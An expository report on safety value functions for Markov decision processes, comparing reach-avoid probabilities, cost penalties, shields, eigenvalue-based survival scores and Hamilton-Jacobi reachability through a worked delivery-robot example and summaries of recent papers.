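# Safety functions for Markov decision processes: shields, reach-avoid specifications and safety critics learned from cost signals

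## Markov decision processes and what counts as safe

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that must avoid serious harm while they learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts on its surroundings step by step, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The rewards measure success at a task, so designers must take further steps to keep a delivery robot, for example, off a staircase. Researchers have developed quite different methods for this. Some compute, from a model, the probability that the agent ends up somewhere it must never be. Others block dangerous actions, cap the average harm the agent does, or let it learn from experience which actions tend to end badly.

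All of these methods use a Markov decision process as the underlying model and rely on a safety value function, which is any function that scores states or actions for safety. The scores are not interchangeable, because a score of 0.1 could be a probability, an expected sum of damage or a distance in metres.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A(s) for each state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For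 example, if a robot slips on wet floors, the state must include whether the floor is wet.

The running example is a robot that starts at a dock D and must make a delivery. It can take a shortcut past a staircase, take a detour to a corridor C, or wait. From the corridor it can continue to the target or return to the dock.

| State | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| D | shortcut | target with probability 0.9, stairs with probability 0.1 |
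| D | detour | C with probability 1 |
| D | wait | D with probability 1 |
| C | proceed | target with probability 0.98, stairs with probability 0.02 |
| C | return | D with probability 1 |

The run ends at the target or at the foot of the stairs. Formally both are absorbing states, which the robot never leaves.

A policy π gives the probability of each action. The simplest policies, called memoryless or stationary, depend only on the current state, and π(a | s) is then the probability of action a in state s. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and this matters for safety.

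The reward r is the number that the agent receives after each step. Here it is 1 when the robot reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The return R is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the second step is worth 0.9 and one on the third step is worth 0.81. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

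Values of neighbouring states constrain each other. The Bellman equation says that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

For a robot that takes the detour and then proceeds, this gives V(C) = 0.98 and V(D) = 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. For one that takes the shortcut, V(D) = 0.9. The best policy satisfies the same equation with a maximum over actions in place of the average, and here it takes the shortcut. A robot that maximises its reward therefore falls down the stairs one time in ten to gain 0.018 in value.

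When nobody knows the transition probabilities, the agent can estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning, on which Sutton published the first formal results in 1988, updates an estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α is a small positive number, and the bracket is the gap between the old prediction and a slightly better informed one. Suppose the robot's estimates are 0.5 for D and 0.98 for C, and α is 0.1. After one detour the gap is 0.882 − 0.5 = 0.382, and the estimate for D rises to about 0.538. The robot makes this correction while it is still in the corridor, whereas with earlier prediction methods it would have had to wait for the final outcome and correct towards that.

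### Forbidden states, target states and temporal logic

A safety problem adds two sets of states to the model. The agent must not enter the forbidden set B and is meant to reach the target set T. In the example, B contains only the stairs and T only the target.

People who specify such requirements formally often use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, list four operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". With ¬ for "not", two formulas cover most of what follows:

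- G ¬forbidden: the agent never enters the forbidden set.
- ¬forbidden U target: the agent reaches the target set, and stays out of the forbidden set until it does. This is the reach-avoid specification.

An "until" formula is true only if the target is eventually reached, whereas "until" in everyday English leaves this open. In the example, a robot that waits at the dock forever therefore satisfies "always avoid" with probability 1 but "avoid until reached" with probability 0. Both probabilities are 0.98 for the detour and 0.9 for the shortcut.

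A formula is true or false of a single run. A policy can produce many runs, so we ask how probable it is that a run satisfies the formula. For example, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) specifies an upper bound on the probability of eventually reaching a bad state, using a diamond instead of F for "eventually".

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, combine the two requirements by maximising the probability of reaching the target first, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering the forbidden set. Their central result shows why policies should be allowed to depend on history. Suppose builders close the corridor, so that the robot can only wait or take the shortcut, and the owner accepts at most a 0.09 probability of a fall. A memoryless robot that takes the shortcut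 with any positive probability per step, however small, eventually takes it and then falls with probability 0.1. The only memoryless policy within the cap is therefore never to leave the dock. A robot with memory can instead choose once at random, taking the shortcut with probability 0.9 and otherwise waiting forever. It then falls with probability 0.09 and delivers with probability 0.81. Using a similar three-state problem, Omidi and colleagues prove that the difference in success probability between memoryless and history-dependent policies can be arbitrarily close to 1.

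### Four meanings of "safe"

So far "safe" has meant staying out of B, with some probability. The literature is less uniform than that. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect definitions that range from never reaching states which humans have labelled unsafe, through obeying human desires, to being able to get back from every state the agent visits. Four meanings recur in the methods that this report compares:

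- No possible failure: no run that the policy can produce enters the forbidden set, a standard that rules out both the shortcut and proceeding from the corridor, and that the strictest shields (components that replace an agent's dangerous actions) enforce.
- A bounded probability of failure: the chance of entering the forbidden set is at most some number p, so that p = 0.05 admits the detour and excludes the shortcut.
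- A bounded expected cost: the average total of some recorded harm stays below a limit, so that if a fall costs 500 euros in repairs and each trip through the corridor 5 euros in scuffed paint, a limit of 20 euros admits the detour, at 15, and excludes the shortcut, at 50.
- A worst moment within a margin: even at its closest approach the robot keeps a set distance from the top step, say half a metre, however uneventful the rest of the run.

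The same behaviour can be safe under one of these meanings and unsafe under another. If repairs become cheaper and a fall costs only 100 euros, the shortcut costs 10 euros on average, which is within the cost limit, but the robot still falls one time in ten. The strictest meaning is also not always usable. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave very irregularly. The robot can rule out every fall only by never delivering anything.

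### Why a penalty in the reward does not settle the matter

One alternative to a separate safety function is to subtract a penalty c from the reward whenever the robot falls, and try to make c large enough that a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will avoid falls.

With a penalty of c, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.1c, the detour 0.882 − 0.018c, and staying at the dock forever 0. The shortcut is best when c is below about 0.22, the detour is best between 0.22 and 49, and staying at the dock is best above 49. Raising the penalty from 1 to 40 therefore doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and it still falls with probability 0.02. Raising it to 50 makes the robot stay at the dock and never do its task.

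If the owner leaves the penalty at 1 but raises the reward for a delivery from 1 to 10, both thresholds rise tenfold, to about 2.2 and 490, and the robot goes back to the shortcut. The probability of a fall rises from 0.02 to 0.1, even though the penalty is unchanged. A penalty sets how much reward it takes to offset a harm, but how much harm results also depends on the other rewards and on the transition probabilities. The same is true of an example MDP from Sutton and Barto, in which a robot that collects empty cans receives 1 per can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If searching on a low battery brings in enough cans, the best policy includes rescues.

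Some caps on risk can't be enforced reliably by any penalty. Suppose the owner accepts a fall probability of up to 0.05. The best policy under that cap takes the shortcut three times in eight and the detour otherwise. It falls with probability exactly 0.05 and has an expected return of about 0.889, against 0.882 for the detour alone. No value of c makes this policy the only optimal one. At the threshold near 0.22, the shortcut and the detour have the same expected return after the penalty, so every mixture of them is equally good, including always taking the shortcut. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a penalty can always replace a cap. An MDP with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a problem with a cap may have only randomised solutions, so even with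 the ideal penalty the learner may pick a policy that breaks the cap.

That bears on what Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture every goal and purpose. The post concludes that the hypothesis is limiting wherever a problem has constraints on value. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what the hypothesis implicitly requires of goals, which is a better question than whether it is simply true.

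A large enough penalty guarantees safety in the strictest sense, provided that a policy with no possible failure exists. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a sufficient penalty of r_max / (pγⁿ(1 − γ)), where r_max is the largest reward and p is the lowest probability of any path of length n. For two-step paths in the robot's problem, p is 0.02 and the formula gives about 617, while the true threshold is 49. A designer who knows only the smallest single transition probability has to use its square for p, which raises the result to about 31,000. The guarantee therefore requires knowledge of the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks, and the less the designer knows, the larger the penalty has to be.

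Large penalties also cause problems in training. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy learning, covers penalties that apply only to harm above a limit. Smooth versions of these, such as a squared excess, generally match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. But large coefficients make the learning signal noisier and the resulting policies overly cautious. An agent also learns from a penalty of any size by incurring it, so it has to try some harmful actions during exploration before the penalty can affect its behavior.

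*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026) tested hand-tuned penalty weights on heating and ventilation in simulated buildings, where the requirement was to keep every room within its comfort band. One planner had the band as a hard constraint, and an otherwise identical planner had a penalty for leaving it. On 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 came within 0.2% of the hard constraint's score. At 3,000 the loss of comfort was six times as large, and at 1,000 the planner in effect abandoned the requirement. On 48 new buildings, the best weight from training, 10,000, scored 3.9% worse than the constraint. A penalty reproduces a constraint only when its weight is above the constraint's shadow price, the marginal cost of meeting the requirement, and that price varied with building and climate.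 The same mechanism applies in the robot example, though a fall down stairs is more serious than a chilly office. When Chen and colleagues trained a learned controller with a fixed penalty, it did not learn to meet the requirement, though they ran only two or three random seeds per method.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also object that penalties make owners less accountable. If an owner raises the permitted probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.1, anyone can see the change and dispute it. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and the heating experiment supports them on this point. When Chen and colleagues rescored their runs with very little weight on comfort, a suitable penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28%. If the owner would trade harm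 for reward at a known rate, a penalty expresses that directly. A cap on the probability of a fall sets no such rate, and checking it requires a function that computes the probability.

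## The probability of reaching a forbidden state before the target

The safety function gives the probability that a run enters the forbidden set B before it reaches the target set T. For a policy π and a starting state s,

f^π(s) = P^π(τ_B < τ_T | the run starts in s)

where τ_B and τ_T are the first times at which the run is in B and in T. The time is infinite for a set that the run never enters. In the robot example, f(D) is 0.1 for the shortcut, 0.02 for the detour followed by "proceed", and 0 for waiting.

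Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*, defined the safety function for Markov chains, which are MDPs with a fixed policy. They call a state p-safe if its safety function is at most p. In their example, a run in state 1 stays there with probability 0.3, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the region of interest. A run in state 2 stays with probability 0.4, leaves with probability 0.5 and enters the forbidden state with probability 0.1. The safety function is 2/21, about 0.095, in state 1 and 1/6, about 0.167, in state 2. With p = 0.1, state 1 is p-safe and state 2 is not, so p-safety depends on the starting state. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, extended the definition to MDPs, where each policy has its own safety function, and minimised cost subject to an upper limit on the safety function.

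### Counting visits

Wisniewski and Bujorianu compute the safety function from the expected number of visits to each state. Take the states that are in neither B nor T, here D and C, and call them intermediate. Under a fixed policy, let M(s, s′) be the probability of moving from intermediate state s to intermediate state s′ in one step:

M(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

A row of M adds up to less than 1 if the run can end in the next step. The matrix power Mⁿ holds the probabilities of being in each intermediate state after n steps without having entered B or T on the way. Adding up all the powers gives the expected number of visits to each intermediate state before the run ends:

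N = I + M + M² + M³ + …

This matrix is the occupation operator. Now let b(s) be the probability of entering B from s in a single step. A run enters B for the first time only once, from one particular state at one particular step. These possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up, and

f = N b

For the detour followed by "proceed", the only non-zero entry of M is M(D, C) = 1, so M² = 0. A run from the dock visits D and C once each, with b(D) = 0 and b(C) = 0.02, so f(D) = 0.02. With the shortcut, the run visits D once and b(D) = 0.1, so f(D) = 0.1.

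The sum is more useful when a policy revisits states. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the dock to decide between waiting and the detour, and another in the corridor to decide between proceeding and returning. Starting from the dock, it visits D four times and C twice on average. Each visit to C carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so f(D) is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The repeated visits make the delivery slower, at an average of six steps instead of two, but not more dangerous.

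Wisniewski and Bujorianu point out that the same matrix yields ordinary values. If a vector of expected one-step rewards replaces b, the product is the expected total reward without discounting. The safety function is therefore a value function for a "reward" of 1 on entering B and 0 otherwise, and it satisfies a Bellman equation:

f(s) = b(s) + Σₛ′ M(s, s′) f(s′)

For the dithering robot in the corridor, this becomes 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02. One can solve these equations directly, or start with a guess for f and apply the right-hand side repeatedly.

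### What goes wrong when the robot can wait

The derivation assumes that the process is transient on the intermediate states, meaning that the run spends only finitely many steps there with probability 1. A robot that waits at the dock forever violates this assumption. Here M(D, D) = 1, so the (D, D) entry of every power of M is also 1, and the expected number of visits is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Since b(D) = 0, f = N b then contains the undefined product of infinity and zero.

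The Bellman equation also fails to determine f(D). For the waiting robot, it reduces to f(D) = f(D), which any number satisfies. Applying it repeatedly just returns the initial guess, so a guess of 1 wrongly implies that a robot that never moves is certain to fall down the stairs.

The problem carries over to the search for the safest policy, where the equations take the minimum over actions:

f(D) = min{0.1, f(C), f(D)}
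f(C) = min{0.02, f(D)}

Any common value between 0 and 0.02 solves both equations. If the iteration starts from 0 at both states, it stays there, which is correct because waiting carries no risk. If it starts from 1 at both states, it gives 0.1 and 0.02 after one round, and 0.02 at both states from the second round on. The value 0.02 is the lowest risk among policies that surely finish, but waiting has a risk of 0. Wisniewski and Bujorianu state that this iteration converges to the safest policy's function from any non-negative start, but in this example it doesn't when it starts from 1.

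Researchers in probabilistic model checking, the field that verifies such models by computer, have long dealt with this. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, stress that the equations have several solutions in general and that the smallest gives the true probabilities. Iteration from zero converges to this solution from below. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) adds that the starting values don't matter provided that the MDP has no end components, which are sets of states that the agent can choose never to leave, such as the dock with the action "wait".

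Iteration that starts from 0 underestimates the risk if it stops early. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a fix that first searches the transition graph for states from which some policy is certain to avoid the forbidden set, and assigns them the value 0. The remaining equations for the minimum then have a single solution, so one can iterate from both 0 and 1 and stop when the two results are close. An upper bound is also easy to check. If applying the right-hand side of the equations once raises none of the values, each value is at least the true probability. The pair (0.02, 0.02) passes this test, which proves that some policy keeps the risk at or below 0.02, regardless of which program produced the pair. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a checker for such certificates, verified it with a proof assistant, and used it to certify reference results in a standard benchmark set.

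### Reaching the target as well

The reach-avoid probability g^π(s) is the probability that a run from s reaches T at some finite time without having entered B by then. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way and calls the set of states where it is at least p a "p-reach-avoid set". If t(s) is the probability of entering T from s in one step, the occupation operator again gives g = N t.

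| Policy from the dock | Safety function | Reach-avoid probability | Run never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Detour, then proceed | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut with probability 0.9, otherwise wait forever | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to 1, but the safety function and the reach-avoid probability add up to 1 by themselves only if the run is certain to end. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that case as follows. From an intermediate state, the next step leads to another intermediate state, to B or to T, so each row of M, together with the matching entries of b and t, sums to 1. In matrix form, (I − M)1 = b + t, where 1 stands for a column of ones. Multiplying by N gives 1 = f + g. This last step uses N(I − M) = I, which requires N to be finite, and N is not finite for the waiting robot.

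If the reach-avoid probability g is at least 0.95, the safety function f is at most 0.05, because f cannot exceed 1 − g. The converse fails whenever the agent can stall, since it may then reach neither the target nor a forbidden state. Minimising the safety function leaves the robot at the dock, whereas maximising the reach-avoid probability makes it take the detour.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu also propose a test that doesn't require solving for f and g. If b(s) ≤ q t(s) at every intermediate state, for some number q, then f ≤ q g everywhere, and if the condition holds with q = p/(1 − p), the policy is p-safe. Checking a state requires only its own transition probabilities. However, the test is strict and can reject policies with low risk. If the robot had a 0.001 chance of slipping while entering the corridor, a step in which it cannot make a delivery, the test would fail for every q, although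 the total risk would be only about 0.021. The waiting robot passes the test for every q.

### The lowest risk that any policy can achieve

The safety function belongs to one policy. A designer may want to know instead how dangerous a state is when the agent does its best from there, and for this *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses the minimal hitting probability:

V_min(s) = inf over all policies π of P^π(the run ever enters B | it starts in s)

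A single policy attains this minimum from every state. The definition also doesn't refer to a target, so harm after a delivery counts as much as harm before it. This makes no difference in the robot example only because the run ends at the target. If the robot had to drive home past the stairs, its minimal hitting probability would include the risk of the drive home, while its safety function would count only the risk before delivery.

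*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) divides the states into two sets according to the minimum probability, over all policies, of reaching a forbidden state. The agent can stay safe with probability at least 1 − α exactly when it starts in a state where this minimum is at most α.

In the example, V_min is 0 at the dock, where the robot can wait, and in the corridor, from which it can return to the dock and wait. The shields paper calls an action safe if it leaves V_min unchanged on average, so the detour, waiting and returning are safe, while the shortcut and "proceed" are not. A robot restricted to safe actions never falls, but it never delivers either. The detour has a value of 0 because the robot can still avoid all risk afterwards, even if it goes on to take the continuation with a risk of 0.02. Used as a forecast, the minimal hitting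 probability is therefore too low for agents that pursue a goal.

### Tasks that never end

Many machines have no final target. If a warehouse robot patrols indefinitely with a 0.001 chance of an accident at every step, it survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. A robot with a 0.0001 chance per step survives them with probability 0.37. Over an unlimited run, both robots have an accident with probability 1, so the safety function is 1 for both. It is also 1 for any other policy whose chance of an accident per step never drops below some fixed positive level. If this holds for every policy, the minimal hitting probability is also 1.

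*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a common engineering model. If the random disturbances are normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, and the safe region is bounded, practically every run eventually leaves the region. The probability of staying safe forever is then zero from every state, but the probability of reaching a target before leaving the region can still be positive. This second probability can distinguish good policies from bad ones where the first cannot, but only in tasks that have a target.

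Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, score how fast the probability of survival decays instead. Let Z(n, s) be the probability that a run from s has not failed after n steps. To survive n + 1 steps the run must move to some next state and survive n more steps from there, so Z(n + 1, s) is the average of Z(n, s′) over next states s′. In a finite model this means multiplying a vector of ones by the same matrix n times. The matrix is again M, now with every state that isn't a failure counted as intermediate. Repeated multiplication by a matrix soon brings out its largest eigenvalue γ and the matching eigenvector φ:

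Z(n, s) ≈ c φ(s) γⁿ

with a constant c that is the same for all states. The eigenvalue scores the policy as a whole, and the eigenvector scores each state relative to the others. The two patrolling robots have γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999, so their chance of survival halves about every 690 and every 6,900 steps.

A second example shows what φ adds. A patrol robot at the dock stays there or enters a slippery corridor, each with probability 0.5. From the corridor it returns to the dock with probability 0.72 and otherwise falls. Here γ = 0.9, and φ is 1 at the dock and 0.8 in the corridor. In the long run, each further step multiplies the probability of survival by 0.9 wherever the robot started, and a robot that started in the corridor is 0.8 times as likely to be intact as one that started at the dock. After only five steps, the survival probabilities are 0.507 from the corridor and 0.637 from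 the dock, a ratio of 0.797. The 0.8 is a ratio of survival probabilities, not a probability itself. It ranks starting points by their long-run prospects, which may differ from their prospects over the next few steps.

For this approximation, Jang and colleagues assume that every safe state can be reached from every other safe state before a failure, and that all other eigenvalues are smaller than γ in absolute value. A robot that strictly alternates between dock and corridor violates the second assumption, because its matrix has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

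For systems without a known model, they train a neural network on recorded transitions to score each state-action pair so that the scores satisfy the eigenvalue equation. Every eigenvector satisfies that equation, so they rely on the training to favour the leading one, as repeated multiplication does, and report that it does so in practice. In four simulated tasks, including one where a four-legged robot runs while balancing a ball, an agent trained with this score as a constraint struck a better balance between reward and time without failure than three baselines.

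They also tried it on a real robot arm that pours almonds into a pan, using 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations. At each step, an imitation policy proposed 50 actions and the arm executed the one with the tenth-highest safety score. This worked better than imitation alone, even imitation of only the successful demonstrations. Always taking the top-scored action worked less well, because the highest-scoring actions tended to be unusual ones that the demonstrations had not covered. Each setting had only 20 trials, so small differences between them mean little. The method also needs recorded failures, and when the policy and score are trained together, the score can overestimate the safety of some regions early in training.

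### Continuous states: certificates and discounting

Positions and speeds are continuous, so there is no finite matrix to sum. A grid over the state space works in up to four or five dimensions, but beyond that it has too many cells to manage.

Sometimes proving a bound is enough. Cao and colleagues compare methods that search for a function v with three properties: it is at most 1 in the target set, at most 0 in the forbidden set, and everywhere else its expected value after the next step is no lower than its current value. Such a v is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, provided that the run surely ends. Otherwise the bound can be badly wrong. For the waiting robot, v(D) = 1 meets all three conditions and gives a lower bound of 1, although the delivery never happens.

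Upper bounds on the probability of harm don't need the proviso. Bujorianu and colleagues show that a non-negative function bounds the safety function from above if it is at least 1 in the forbidden set and never increases in expectation. In this respect, proving that a system avoids a set of states is easier than proving that it reaches one. Both kinds of certificate need a model of the dynamics, and the search for certificates is well understood mainly for polynomial dynamics.

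Without a model, the agent has to learn from samples, and the Bellman equation again lacks a unique solution. The usual fix in reinforcement learning is discounting. If every step multiplies the value by a factor below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and iteration finds it from any starting point. But Pan and colleagues show that this solution is only a lower bound on the probability, because a success after n steps counts as γⁿ, where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps scores 0.13.

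Discounting can also change how policies rank. In the robot example with γ = 0.9, the shortcut's discounted value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the detour's is 0.81 × 0.98 = 0.794, so the shortcut ranks higher even though the robot falls five times as often on it. Pan and colleagues correct for the delay by dividing by the average discount over successful runs. The result is closer to the probability but is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on it.

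### Learning the probability without discounting

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, keep the target set but use no discount factor. They run a fixed policy in a simulator, store pairs of successive states, and use them to train a neural network by temporal-difference learning. The training value for a state is 0 in the forbidden set, 1 in the target set, and otherwise the network's current estimate for the next state. They assume that every run eventually reaches one of the two sets, and note that the equation for the value function may have several solutions if some runs don't. They derive this equation but don't prove that the network converges.

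Their evidence is therefore experimental. To establish the ground truth, they ran 4,000 simulations for each of 1,000 test states per system and used a 99.5% confidence interval to decide whether the policy's success probability was above or below 0.99. Fewer than 4.5% of states remained undecided. They compared their method with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), which assumes that noise always produces the worst disturbance within a bound.

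In a one-dimensional test problem with noise up to four times as strong as the control, LCRL finds no state outside the target from which success is guaranteed, while the probabilistic method marks a large region from which success is likely. In a race between two simulated drones, with 12 state variables, the probabilistic method missed fewer dangerous states at the standard thresholds. LCRL could match it only by raising its threshold until more than 6% of states were false alarms. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, LCRL's median rate of missed dangers was about 4% higher, and the probabilistic method gave almost no false alarms. However, the probabilistic method was much slower, taking about 30,600 seconds on Hopper compared with 361 for LCRL. The ground truth also favors the probabilistic method because it counts random failures rather than worst cases, and LCRL's caution would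 be appropriate against a real adversary.

In a further test relevant to the endless tasks above, Fontanari and colleagues retrained the Hopper network with failures but no target, counting a fall within 500 steps as a failure. The retrained network labelled every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. When only failure states have a fixed value, a failure probability of 1 in every state solves the equation, and the network converged to that solution.

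They also used the network to switch from a fast hopping policy to a more cautious one when the predicted probability of success dropped below 0.99. At the noise level used in training, average successes rose from 90.8 to 97.2 out of 100, still short of the 99 expected from the threshold. They attribute the shortfall to the fast policy reaching states that the training data covered poorly.

### Adding the differential equation

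Fontanari and colleagues evaluate a given policy. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) look for the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve within a time limit. Waiting is no longer a problem, because every run ends at the time limit and a robot still at the dock scores 0.

One approach adds the remaining time to the state, freezes the run once it enters the target or forbidden set, and gives a reward of 1 at the deadline if the run is in the target set. The expected total reward then provably equals the reach-avoid probability, so standard learning algorithms apply without a discount. If the edge of the target is smoothed, this value also provably converges to the unique solution of a partial differential equation as the time steps shrink.

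A second way to train the network is to penalise it wherever its output violates that equation or the known boundary values. A third result uses the size of these violations to bound the difference between the network's output and the probability that the learned policy achieves. The theorem shows that a constant in the bound exists but does not calculate it, so the result explains why the penalty helps but does not give a numerical error bound for a particular network. The theorem also assumes noise in every direction of the state space.

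Training on the equation alone is unreliable. In a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, six of ten runs collapsed to an almost trivial function. Their violations of the equation were no larger than those of the four successful runs, so the training loss could not be used to detect the failures. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore begin with temporal-difference learning and introduce the equation gradually. All ten of their runs found a nearly optimal policy, with errors as small as those of the successful equation-only runs. Temporal-difference learning alone also found such a policy every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately.

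The harder test is a simulated car that has to reach a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. The problem has eight dimensions, including time. The mean squared error against simulated success rates was 0.0657 for temporal-difference learning alone and 0.0586 for the combined method. The combined method was more accurate in states far from those that temporal-difference learning had visited, but less accurate close to them. An error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.24 in a probability. A network with errors that large can help to rank states, but not to determine whether the risk is below 0.05.

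## Safety values that record the worst moment of a trajectory

A probability of failure does not measure how close a successful run came to failing. A robot that passes one centimetre from the top step on every delivery, but never falls, has a safety function of 0. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, instead scores states by how close a run comes to failing. Its basic form assumes a deterministic system, in which the current state and action determine the next state.

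The starting point is a margin function ℓ(s), a signed measure of how far state s is from failure. It is negative inside the forbidden set and positive or zero elsewhere. The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value is the best achievable minimum of the margin over time:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ), for a run that starts in s

If V(s) is at least 0, some policy keeps a run starting from s out of the forbidden set forever. If V(s) is negative, the run reaches that set under every policy. Because V(s) records the worst moment of the run, long stretches of good behaviour can't compensate for one bad moment, as they could in a sum of rewards.

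The worst moment of a run is either now or later, which gives a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s under action a. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. Grid methods can usually solve it only up to about five dimensions.

### A car that has already crashed, in effect

A car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Once a second, the driver either holds the speed or brakes to reduce it by 5 metres per second, and the car then travels at the new speed for one second. The margin is the distance to the wall in metres, and a negative margin means the car would be that far past the wall's surface. Suppose the car starts 25 metres away and the driver brakes every second until it stops.

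| Seconds | Speed | Margin | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The Bellman equation fills in the last column from the bottom up. At the start the car is undamaged and has 25 metres of clear road, but the value is already −5 because stopping from 20 metres per second takes 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres. At that speed, the value is the length of clear road minus 30.

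At 20 metres per second, the car covers 20 metres if the driver holds the speed for one more second. The driver can therefore wait another second if the wall is at least 50 metres away, but must brake at once if it is between 30 and 50 metres away. Below 30 metres, a crash is certain.

### Making the equation learnable

For a car parked 10 metres from the wall, the equation is V = min{10, V}, and every number up to 10 solves it. The correct solution is the largest, 10, whereas for the minimal hitting probability it was the smallest. Iteration converges to it if the initial guess is the margin. But a neural network starts from arbitrary values, and if its initial value for the parked car were −50, iteration would never change it.

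Convergence proofs in reinforcement learning usually require the update to be a contraction, which means that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by a fixed factor below 1. This update leaves guesses of 0 and 8 for the parked car exactly 8 apart. An early remedy came from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, who discounted the margins over time and obtained a contraction with a single solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning with this backup, the rule that computes a state's new value from its successors:

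V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends now, in which case only the current margin counts. With γ = 0.9, one update changes the guesses of 0 and 8 to 1 and 8.2, and further updates bring both to 10. Fisac and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience, and checked the resulting values against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than a grid can handle.

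Discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe. The current margin is never smaller than the minimum it is mixed with, so the mixture can only raise the value. For the car 25 metres from the wall, the discounted value is −2.6 with γ = 0.95, −0.2 with γ = 0.9 and +4.0 with γ = 0.8. The car is certain to crash, but the positive value at γ = 0.8 classifies it as safe.

In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) call this discount ad hoc because it does not come from an objective for a whole trajectory. The version by Akametalu and colleagues does come from such an objective, but it gives late failures less weight, so its safe set can also be wrong. This error disappears only in the limit of no discounting, where the contraction is also lost.

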